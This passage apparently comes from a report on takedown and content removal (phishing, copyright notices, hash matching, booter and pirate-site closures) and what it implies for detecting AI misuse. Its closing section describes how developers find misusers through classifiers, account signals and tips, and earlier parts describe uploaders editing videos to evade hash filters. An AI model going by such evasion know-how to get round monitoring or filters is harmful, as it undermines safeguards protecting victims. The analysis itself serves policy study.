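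The companies objected to sharing their lists of phishing sites. Eric Olson of Cyveillance, which sold removal services, argued that finding sites is expensive, and that the best companies would leave the business if they were forced to give their lists to weaker rivals. In response, Moore proposed a club in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* Members would pool their lists, and those who received more than they gave would pay a finder's fee. The fee would preserve the reward for searching, but one reader pointed out that a dishonest member could cheat by creating phishing sites and then "finding" them.

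### Deadlines set by law

Governments have tried to use laws to create the urgency that banks already have. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which covers terrorist content, a national authority assesses the material and sends the host a removal order. The host must delete the material or block it throughout the Union "within one hour of receipt of the removal order", according to EU Monitor's text of the regulation. The preamble justifies the one-hour limit by how fast such material spreads. At least 12 hours before sending a host its first order, the authority must explain the procedure, except in emergencies such as a threat to life. Systematic breaches can cost a platform up to 4 percent of its turnover, according to the Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online*.

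The early evidence on compliance is favourable but thin. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counts at least 349 orders by the end of 2023 and describes the response as swift in most cases. Telegram and the Internet Archive met the deadline for Spain's first two orders, which concerned a far-right document and an Islamic State video. Germany offers a better test, because police there tried voluntary requests first. In October 2023 they asked hosts to remove propaganda from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The hosts did not respond, so the police sent orders, and the hosts then blocked the material in time. A legal duty can therefore work after a voluntary request has failed, at least when a determined authority uses it.

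The one-hour limit starts only when the order arrives, so it doesn't cover the time an authority takes to find the material and decide whether to order its removal, which is often the larger part of the exposure time. Governments were also slow to set up the system. The regulation applied from June 2022, and in January 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states, mainly for failing to designate an authority.

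Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content, according to PPC Land's *India forces social media into three hour takedown deadline* (2026). Hairsine's *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (2026) reports that the three hours start when the authorities request removal. The same amendment requires platforms to label AI-generated material, but the shorter limits apply to all content, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). The United States gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. Europe's revised hate-speech code is less strict than any of these rules, since platforms need only make their best efforts to review content within 24 hours, and the review need not end in removal.

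### What speed costs

A host with an hour to act has little time to check whether a complaint is right. The EU regulation addresses this by having an authority assess the content before ordering its removal. The authority must give reasons for the order, and an authority in the host's home country can overturn the order.

US copyright law does not require a court to find material illegal before a host removes it. The R Street Institute (2024) objects that an accusation alone is enough to make a host take material down. Hosts have a reason to comply, since ignoring a valid notice risks an expensive lawsuit, while deleting lawful material usually risks only annoying a customer. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* describes a false notice that briefly suppressed an article about a search-marketing firm.

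Moore and Clayton recount two experiments that tested hosts with false copyright claims. In 2003 researchers at Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, first published in 1859, and complained anonymously that it was still in copyright. The British host deleted it. The American host first asked for the declaration under penalty of perjury that US law requires, and the researchers would not sign one. In 2004 a Dutch group repeated the test with ten hosts and another nineteenth-century text. Seven removed it, taking between three hours and three days. In neither experiment did a customer contest the claim, so the results probably overstate how often such claims would lead to permanent removal.

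The main evidence on real notices is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They examined a random sample of about 1,800 requests from the 108 million that Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, received over six months. In about 4 percent, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity, for instance because the notice was incomplete or the use might have been legal. Almost all the requests concerned Google's web search, where rightsholders use automated systems to send notices in bulk, so these percentages may not hold for other services.

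*A Roadmap to Reform Section 512 of the Copyright Act*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, argues that the takedown system has protected online services from legal risk and helped them grow, but has served copyright owners less well. A questionable notice doesn't necessarily lead to a wrongful removal, since a badly written one may still point to a real illegal copy. Even so, the 4 percent that were plain mismatches would amount to more than four million requests in six months. Neither a sender nor a host handling millions of notices can check each one by hand.

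### Who would ask an AI developer to act

A bank can see a fake page that imitates its site, loses money while the page is up, and knows whom to contact. Few victims of AI misuse are in that position. A widower cheated by a dating scammer may complain to the dating site or the police, but he doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the letters, so no complaint reaches the chatbot's developer.

The fake escrow agents are the closest parallel in the 2008 data. They did not impersonate anyone, and their victims learned of the fraud too late and could not get the sites removed themselves. Volunteers handled the removals instead. The sites lasted nine days on average, even though the volunteers already knew about them.

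Unlike those volunteers, an AI developer can search its own logs and close an account without asking anybody. But the victims bear the losses from misuse, while the developer pays for each investigation and may lose a customer. It investigates to protect its reputation, limit its legal exposure and follow its own principles, and how fast it finds misuse depends on how much it decides to spend on investigations. A deadline like the EU's would not change that, because it would run only from the time somebody complained.

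Often another company has the information a developer is missing. If a phisher uses a chatbot to write a fake bank page, the bank will have the page removed, perhaps within hours, but the phisher's chatbot account stays open unless someone alerts the developer. Like the removal companies, two developers may each know about offenders whom the other is still serving. They could share this information, but they are also competitors, and the information is about their own users.

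Some cases do have a motivated complainant. A person who appears in a sexual deepfake usually wants it removed immediately, but the request goes to the site that shows the image, not the company whose model made it. The owner of a stolen API key also has a motive to complain, because the thief's requests appear on the owner's bill. Even so, the hacktivist who used stolen keys against European parties and media continued for a month.

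## Removed material that is posted again

Even a motivated and quick copyright owner gets only one copy removed at a time. The uploader can post another in a few seconds, while the owner has to find it, write a notice and wait for the host. Suppose a pirate reposts a film an hour after each removal, and the owner needs five hours to find the new copy and get it deleted. By the earlier formula for returning offenders, the film is online 83 percent of the time. There are also usually many copies online at once, and a viewer who finds one link dead tries the next, so the pirates may lose few viewers even if nine copies out of ten are removed.

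### Twenty-one billion links

Copyright owners ask Google to drop links to illegal copies from its search results, but the pages themselves stay online. Google says it processes these requests in about six hours on average.

Copyright owners had reported 21.3 billion links to Google by 28 November 2026, according to Google's downloadable data, cited in Van der Sar's *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Google's public transparency report still showed 17.9 billion because the page had not updated since May. Owners reported more than five billion links in 2025 alone, whereas fifteen years earlier Google handled about 250,000 notices in a year, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Growth has been uneven. Between 2019 and 2021, the total took almost two years to rise by a billion, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Search Takedown Requests Rush to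 8 Billion at Record Pace*. In 2026, the number of links reported each month rose from 397 million in January to 560 million in August, then fell to 394 million in October.

One company caused the October fall. Link-Busters, which reports links for large book publishers, sent about ten million a day in late September, then fewer than 25,000 a day from 2 to 6 October. The reason is unknown, but book piracy is very unlikely to have nearly stopped for those five days. The count measures how many links the owners' software reports, which is only loosely related to the amount of piracy. In November, 54 percent of the reported links weren't in Google's index. Google accepts such reports anyway and blocks the links in advance.

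Enforcement also generates some of the reports. When a pirate site loses its search listing or a court blocks it, it can move to a new address, where every page has a new link to report. In 2026, copyright owners reported about 84 million links at each of three addresses of Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, so they were probably reporting the same catalogue three times. They also have to notify each search engine separately. Microsoft received reports of another 255 million links for Bing in the first half of 2026.

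Rising volume is good evidence that removal within hours, repeated billions of times, has not stopped the supply of new links. It doesn't prove that piracy is growing. It also doesn't prove that removal is useless, because nobody can observe how many people would have found pirate copies if Google had removed nothing.

### How hash matching works

With hash matching, platforms don't have to find every copy of removed material from scratch. A hash is a string of digits that a program computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Two files with the same exact, or cryptographic, hash are almost certainly identical. But changing one pixel changes the exact hash completely, so an uploader can defeat it by saving the picture again at slightly lower quality. A perceptual hash is meant to change only a little when the picture does.

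Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from Britain's communications regulator, works through a simplified example. The program turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five by five squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Ofcom's picture gives

$$01000\;\;01010\;\;01010\;\;01111\;\;11011$$

To compare two pictures, the program counts the digits that differ. A small logo might darken one bright square, changing one digit. Flipping the picture left to right reverses each group of five, which changes four digits. If the platform treats up to three differences as a match, it catches the copy with the logo but misses the flipped one. A threshold of four catches both, but it also flags more unrelated pictures.

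The platform stores the hash of each item it has removed and checks the hash of each new upload against the list. The platform doesn't have to keep the item, so companies can share hashes of material that would be illegal to distribute. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a database of hashes for terrorist material, which covers 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025). In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 items to its list of child sexual abuse images and videos. Ofcom points out that outsiders can't easily check these lists for mistakes, partly because possessing the originals may be a crime.

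Matching can fail by missing a copy or by flagging an innocent picture. PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook, has 256 binary digits, and a common rule counts two pictures as a match if no more than 30 differ. Two random strings would differ in about 128, so they would almost never match. Unrelated pictures are more likely to match, because real pictures resemble one another far more than random strings do. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, shows groups of unrelated pictures whose 64-digit hashes differ by a single digit. One group has a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background.

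In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) set thresholds so strict that only one comparison in ten million would produce a false match. The best method recognised 75.5 percent of altered images. But a platform compares each upload with the whole list, so an innocent picture would have a 4 percent chance of matching something in a list of 400,000 entries, roughly the size of the terrorism database. The real figure could be lower, since near-identical product photographs caused most of the false matches in that test. Still, a longer list needs a stricter threshold, which misses more copies. A platform can instead keep a loose threshold and pay people to check the matches, as Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* recommends for intimate images.

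### Content ID

YouTube applies the same idea to copyright with Content ID, which it launched in 2007. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and YouTube scans each upload for matches. When it finds one, it does what the owner chose in advance, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*. The owner can choose to block the video, take the advertising money from it, or just collect viewing statistics.

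YouTube's Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The 4,454 copyright owners who used it accounted for 99.5 percent of all copyright actions on YouTube. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67 percent of those disputes.

The low dispute rate is weak evidence that the claims are right. Owners chose to earn money from more than 90 percent of them, which leaves the video online, so many uploaders have little reason to object. The 67 percent is also hard to interpret, because an owner who doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days loses it, whoever was right. But it does mean that owners failed to defend about 8.7 million claims in a year. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Keller (2021) took the first figures YouTube published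 as evidence that filters block too much.

A match shows that two recordings are the same, but not that the claimant owns the recording or that the use is illegal. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos. They call the technology advanced but criticize the institutional arrangements around it.

Content ID also misses copies. YouTube describes channels that mirror a video, put a frame around it, change its colours or shift the pitch of the sound. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports on unauthorised clips with more than 250 million combined views. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time it reached cinemas.

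### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. Facebook published its account in two statements, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen).

The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and none of those watching reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video started and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, when it had about 4,000 views. That is quick compared with phishing or copyright takedowns, but before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the forum 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

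Facebook hashed the original and removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these, or about 80 percent, at upload, before anyone could see them. It removed the other roughly 300,000 after they had appeared on the site. Facebook did not say how many people saw those, and the 80 percent excludes any copies it never found.

Most of the copies that got through had been altered. Rosen describes a core group of uploaders who kept editing the video to avoid a match. Many other people made it harder to match without meaning to, by filming a television with a phone or recording their own screen, and websites cut the video into new formats to attract visitors. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It added a system that compared soundtracks, which could recognise a video even when its picture had changed too much to match. Rosen says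 official Islamic State propaganda had been easier to block because news channels don't rebroadcast it and few people outside a small following share it.

Facebook passed the 800 versions to the shared terrorism database and began experimenting with sharing links as well as hashes. It rejected a delay on live broadcasts, arguing that with millions of broadcasts a day, a delay would not solve the problem and would slow down reports from viewers. In August 2019, it released its photo- and video-matching software for anyone to use (Davis and Rosen, 2019, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*). This gave small companies a tool they could not have built, but it also lets uploaders test their edits against the software before posting.

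The industry now has a joint emergency procedure, which it activated seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) and its previous annual report. These counts don't show how well the procedure works. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found copies of the Christchurch video on Facebook a year after the attack.

### The argument over staydown

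Staydown means keeping removed material from being posted again. Copyright owners want the law to require it. Under American rules, an owner has to send a new notice for each copy, even to a host that deleted the same file the day before. The host already has the file and could compare every upload with it, while the owner has to search from outside. Large hosts can do this. In the second half of 2023, YouTube blocked more than four million uploads for copying videos it had already removed at an owner's request.

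The main objection to filters is that they block lawful copying. Fair use under US law can include quoting a film to criticise or mock it. A reviewer and a pirate may upload the same two minutes with identical hashes, which is the dual-use problem again. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that filters therefore prevent lawful expression. Takedown notices also affect lawful material, but a filter blocks a video before anyone has seen it, so fewer people can notice the mistake.

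Another objection to requiring filters is their cost. YouTube has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, and a small host that had to build comparable ones might close. That would leave the market to companies that can already afford a filter.

Under Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, a platform is liable for its users' illegal copies unless it has made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. It must also act quickly on notices and try to prevent the same work from being uploaded again. To balance these duties, the directive protects quotation, criticism and parody, gives users a complaints procedure with human review, and places lighter duties on small new companies. Poland challenged the filtering duty as a threat to free expression. The EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022, but only for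 filters that can adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A platform does not have to block an upload if it would need to assess the content independently to know that it was illegal. A filter can therefore block an entire film, but the platform has to wait for a notice before removing a disputed clip.

Staydown is a form of prevention. Someone must still find the first copy and have it removed, but the platform then blocks further copies at upload, before they can do harm. Online copyright enforcement began with takedown notices, but the largest video host later added a filter that now handles nearly all of its copyright cases. Copyright is therefore weaker evidence for purely reactive defence than its origins suggest.

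### Material without an original

Hash matching requires a known original, so it helps with AI misuse only when the harm comes from copies, such as reposts of a sexual deepfake. A model can produce a new image or letter each time at almost no cost, and a scammer who sends each victim a different letter leaves no copies to match. Even when offenders spread a single video, they can use a model to create 800 versions of it, which previously took a crowd of people with phones.

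To catch new items, the platform has to recognise a category, such as scam letters or terrorist videos. Perceptual hashes can't do this. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar pictures of different hamburgers may. Recognising categories takes a classifier trained on many examples, and Facebook's classifiers had missed the original Christchurch broadcast. Rosen says this was because such attacks are rare, so there was little to train on, and because the footage resembled the video games that thousands of people stream. If the system had flagged all of those game streams, reviewers might have overlooked the real attack.

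Detecting categories of material also produces more false alarms. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 1,000 come from an AI-run propaganda campaign. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the propaganda and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 900 propaganda posts and 9,990 others, so only about one flagged post in twelve would be propaganda. Removing all flagged posts automatically would mostly delete lawful speech, and having people check them first would slow removal.

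Watermarks partly solve this problem, because they can identify new material without an original to compare it with. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark their models' output in a form that software can detect, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to older systems too. But a watermark shows only that an AI system made an image, and most generated images are harmless. As Kazempourradi and colleagues note, people can also remove watermarks, and someone who runs an open-weight model may never add one.

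The developer of a hosted model can see from its logs that 500 different letters came from one account, so it doesn't have to recognise each one. Closing the account stops further letters, provided the scammer can't open another.

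## Banned offenders and closed services that come back

A ban or closure prevents less harm if the offender can easily start again or if the closed service's customers find a new one.

### The repeat-infringer rule

Section 512, the US law behind copyright takedown notices, protects a provider only if it adopts and reasonably carries out a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute doesn't define a repeat infringer, as Sawicki points out in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, so each provider must decide how many complaints justify termination. Some providers echo the statute's wording. Plagiarism Today's *How to Create a Repeat Infringer Policy* quotes Facebook's promise to disable accounts "when appropriate", along with similar clauses from YouTube and GoDaddy.

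The vague wording allows for differences between services. Someone who loses a social media account can open one elsewhere, but someone whose only local broadband provider disconnects them may have no internet at home. According to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office draws this comparison and suggests that Congress consider slowing a persistent pirate's connection instead. Bans are therefore most effective when offenders have no substitute for the service, which is also when they are hardest to justify.

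### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet service to about six million American subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to find people illegally sharing songs and trace them to IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

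Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice. After further notices, it cut the connection until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and was warned directly. After 13 notices Cox could terminate the account, but it rarely did. By Sony's count, Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement in the period at issue and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Sony also produced messages in which Cox employees put subscribers' payments ahead of acting on the notices. Terminating a subscriber would have cost Cox money, while the record companies bore the losses from piracy.

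Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement that the notices identified. If that is right, most offenders stopped without a ban. But the figure is Cox's own, and it presumably counts subscribers who learned to hide from MarkMonitor as having stopped. Disconnection also does harm that the number of notices doesn't reflect. A household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory may share one IP address, so Cox could not tell which user had broken the law, and cutting the connection would punish all of them.

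In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 per work, according to *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (Stohr, 2026). Cox could not rely on Section 512 because an earlier court decision had denied it that protection for the period. The jury accepted two theories of liability for its subscribers' infringement. Contributory liability applies when a company helps an infringer, and vicarious liability applies when a company could control the infringement and profited directly from it.

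A federal appeals court upheld the contributory infringement finding in 2024, reasoning that it was enough for Cox to keep supplying a service to people it knew would use it to infringe. The court rejected the vicarious infringement finding because Cox earned the same subscription fee whether or not a customer pirated music. It also threw out the damages.

On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the contributory finding as well. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven of them joined an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. Thomas wrote that a provider is liable only if it intends people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no other substantial use. Knowing about infringers and failing to disconnect them is not enough. Sony objected that this would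 make the repeat-infringer rule pointless, since providers would not need protection from a liability they didn't face. Thomas answered that the rule gives providers a defence but does not impose a duty on them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but thought the majority had made the rule obsolete. She imagined a customer who asks a new provider for a connection because a more scrupulous one has cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's decision, the new provider could sell him the connection without risk. Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the rule would no longer do anything for companies like Cox.

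The repeat-infringer condition is still in the statute, but companies that only supply connections now have little legal reason to meet it. Websites that store users' files may have more reason, since they can control what they host and the ruling did not change vicarious liability. Record companies have dropped similar suits against other providers. Another provider, RCN, says its 2019 case is the last of its kind, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. The ruling concerns only copyright, but Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine lawyers citing it in disputes over AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it.

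### Closing pirate sites

The Cox case involved only 32 terminations, so it provides almost no evidence about what banned people do next. Researchers have learned more from the closure of whole services. Critics call such closures whack-a-mole, arguing that a new service appears as soon as one is shut down. The economist Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak that he and Michael Smith had set out to test this argument (*Megaupload Shutdown Boosted Movie Revenues*, 2013).

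Megaupload was a storage site whose users shared links to files, many of them pirated films. The US government shut it down in January 2012. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2013) compared changes in film sales across countries, because sales before and after the closure would also differ with the season and the films on release. If the closure sent pirates to legal shops, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular. Three major studios supplied weekly figures for digital sales and rentals from September 2011 to May 2012, according to the entry *Danaher and Smith (2013)* in Copyright Evidence, a catalogue of copyright research.

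*Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. This is evidence against the strict whack-a-mole view, under which every pirate would have moved to another pirate site. The revenue gain doesn't measure how far piracy fell, since many people who lose access to a free film don't buy it. The data end about four months after the closure, which is too early to tell whether the gain lasted.

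A German case turned out differently. In June 2011 police arrested the operators of kino.to, the country's leading site for pirated films and television, and took it offline. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries before and after the shutdown. Users quickly switched to other pirate sites, and the closure did little to reduce piracy or increase legal viewing. In an earlier version of the study, kino.to's users cut their piracy by 30 percent in the first four weeks, while their use of legal services rose by only 2.5 percent. After the raid, several sites shared a market that one had dominated, which would make the next raid less effective.

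The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one study measured revenue and the other measured browsing. If a small share of a large number of pirates switched to buying, digital sales could rise noticeably while most piracy continued. The availability of legal alternatives may also matter. Netflix did not reach Germany until 2014, so a kino.to user in 2011 had fewer legal services to switch to.

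British courts provided a better test of how much the number of substitutes matters, because they ordered internet providers to block one pirate site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012 and many at once later. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. After the 2012 block, Pirate Bay users visited other pirate sites more often, or used services that disguise their location to get round the block, and their use of legal sites did not rise.

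Courts ordered blocks on 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. After the 2014 orders, affected users increased their use of paid legal services by 7 to 12 percent, and the 2013 orders had similar results. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier paper on the 2014 blocks by Danaher, Smith and Telang, estimates that total piracy among affected users fell by 22 percent. A court that blocks 53 sites has probably blocked users' second choices as well as their favourites, but more than three quarters of the piracy continued.

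### Closing services that sell attacks

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and customers need no technical skill. Many customers are young people who use the attacks to disconnect rivals from online games. Booters resemble AI misuse more closely than pirated films do, because they sell a harmful capability to people who could not produce it themselves.

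Researchers can count the attacks directly by running decoy machines that look like the badly configured computers that booters use to amplify traffic, and recording each attempt to use one. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the rising trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger police campaign that began in December 2022, using two sets of decoys, alerts from a security company and the booters' own published attack counters.

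The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall by its length. For example, a 30 percent fall lasting ten weeks prevents as many attacks as a complete stop lasting three weeks.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Length of fall | Equivalent weeks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
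| The FBI seizes 15 domain names, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI and partners seize 49 domain names, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | At most 1.2–2.4 |
| The same campaign seizes 13 more, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | – |

Even the most effective action in the table prevented only about 7 percent of a year's attacks. If police repeated the December 2018 operation every ten weeks with the same result, they would keep attacks about a third below the trend.

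The May 2023 seizures give reason to doubt that repeated takedowns work so well. In the first wave, police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three never returned, while 25 came back under new names, half of those within 19 hours. The second wave hit 11 booters, nine of which had already come back once, and all 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Once operators had registered a new name, though, they got the site running in a median of two hours, down from eight in the first wave. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave removed the less committed operators and left the stubborn ones. But the second wave was also much smaller, which may be why it failed.

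The booters that came back after the December seizures drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits at their replacement sites than at the originals. Their operators announced the new addresses on Telegram, but many customers missed the news or stayed away. Three quarters of the IP addresses from which people visited the seized sites had connected to only one of them. The earlier formula for returning offenders leaves out this loss of visits because it treats a returned booter as fully restored. By that formula, the seizures achieved almost nothing against these booters, since a booter that is offline for 19 hours and then runs until the next seizure nearly five months later is active more than 99 percent of the time.

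The number of attacks nevertheless recovered within about six weeks, even though visits to the seized booters' new sites stayed low. New booters or other methods of attack must have accounted for the recovery. A takedown can thus ruin a booter's business without protecting the victims of attacks for long. Counting how many closed sites reopened would have missed both the loss of visitors and the recovery in attacks.

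### How far to trust the measured falls

None of these actions was an experiment. Collier and colleagues first found the dips in the data and then matched them to events. Because police acted against booters several times a year, some dips would line up with an event by chance. The number of attacks also tends to drop around Christmas. Two of the four measures that Vu and colleagues used fell significantly in December 2021, when there was no takedown, so the effect of the 2022 seizures may be smaller than the table suggests. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues studied the December 2018 operation with data from internet networks and found a smaller reduction than Collier and colleagues did. They also found that, within three days, one seized booter was active under a new name and ranked among the world's million most visited sites.

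The differences between countries make it less likely that attacks fell after the seizures by coincidence. The December 2018 seizures had no measurable effect on attacks in France, where many customers probably used French-language booters that the FBI had not touched. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands for four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute the rise to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The other studies don't count this harm from takedowns.

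### Banned communities

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned several forums for harassment, including one devoted to abusing fat people and another to racism against Black people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the members of those two forums did next. More of them stopped using Reddit than the researchers would have expected without a ban. Those who stayed cut their use of the forums' characteristic hate speech by at least 80 percent, and such speech did not rise significantly in the other Reddit forums they moved to.

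The ban worked for Reddit, though the study could not track people who had left for another site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) tracked two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against their forums: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Each new site had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old forum. But former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation in their posts after the move.

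So a ban can reduce the total amount of harmful material while making what is left worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 1,000 posts a day, of which 10 percent are abusive. After a ban, its members set up a new site with 400 posts a day, of which 20 percent are abusive. The share of abusive posts has doubled, but their number has fallen from 100 a day to 80. If harm grows with the number of abusive posts people see, the ban is an improvement. But it may not be an improvement if the main danger is that a few members turn violent, which post counts don't measure. Those members now spend their time in more extreme company, away from moderators.

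The reduction may also be temporary. In late 2022 several technology companies tried to shut down a forum known for organised harassment by refusing to serve it. Vu and colleagues note that the forum recovered after a few months, even though the companies acted quickly and competently.

### When whack-a-mole can be won

These measurements show that takedown isn't futile. Attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks, the studios gained revenue, and hate speech on Reddit dropped sharply. But the results are consistent with the view that closing one service rarely reduces the total for long. The longest fall in the booter data lasted 13 weeks.

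The effect of a takedown depends largely on how many substitutes remain. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone sent users to its rivals, whereas blocking 19 or 53 sites sent some users to legal services. Seizing Webstresser, the largest booter, reduced attacks for three weeks, while the wider seizures eight months later reduced them for ten. Closing several services at once also makes it harder for the survivors to absorb the displaced users. Collier and colleagues found that smaller booters sometimes stopped working under the rush of new customers. They add that closures can concentrate a market, which makes the next action more effective. After December 2018, a single booter held about 60 percent of the market. But the kino.to raid fragmented its market, so police can't count on closures to have this effect.

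A closed service can return easily if it needs only a new domain name, but returning is harder if customers then have to find it again. This may be why HackForums achieved the longest fall in the table by closing the section where booters advertised and customers compared them, even though this took no booters offline. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it shut in April 2018, and later imitators failed to catch on.

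Arrests should stop an operator from starting again the next day, but they don't stop anyone else from serving the same customers. Police arrested operators in the kino.to, Webstresser and December 2018 cases, with very different results, so arrests alone can't explain which closures worked. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective. They found no consistent effect from sentencing operators, although falls of 24 and 40 percent followed two such cases.

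Police have also tried to reduce the number of new customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while it ran, though attacks on American targets kept rising. Growth resumed a few months after the advertisements ended.

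Most of these measures work because booters, pirate sites and forums need an audience, which is slow to rebuild. The same is true of networks that resell access to AI models. A lone scammer who loses a chatbot account has no customers to win back and needs only another account, so the declines measured here probably overstate the effect of banning such a person.

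## How long AI misuse runs before developers notice

Researchers could measure how quickly phishing was detected because victims' visits to phishing sites left records that outsiders could study. But most of the evidence on AI misuse comes from developers' own accounts of the cases they caught.

### How a developer finds misuse

Detection often starts with the classifiers that screen requests and answers. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the chikungunya virus at a military research institute, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude models from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

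Other signals come from the account and don't depend on what the user writes. For example, many new accounts may connect through the same proxy server or pay with stolen cards. Anthropic can ask users it suspects to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't.

Investigators then use public sources and the company's logs to try to work out who is behind the activity and which other accounts belong to it. Some cases begin with an outside tip, as did two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. In one, a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner exposed a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. In the other, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI shared a tip about a returning offender, which led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya.

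### Why a single request rarely gives misuse away

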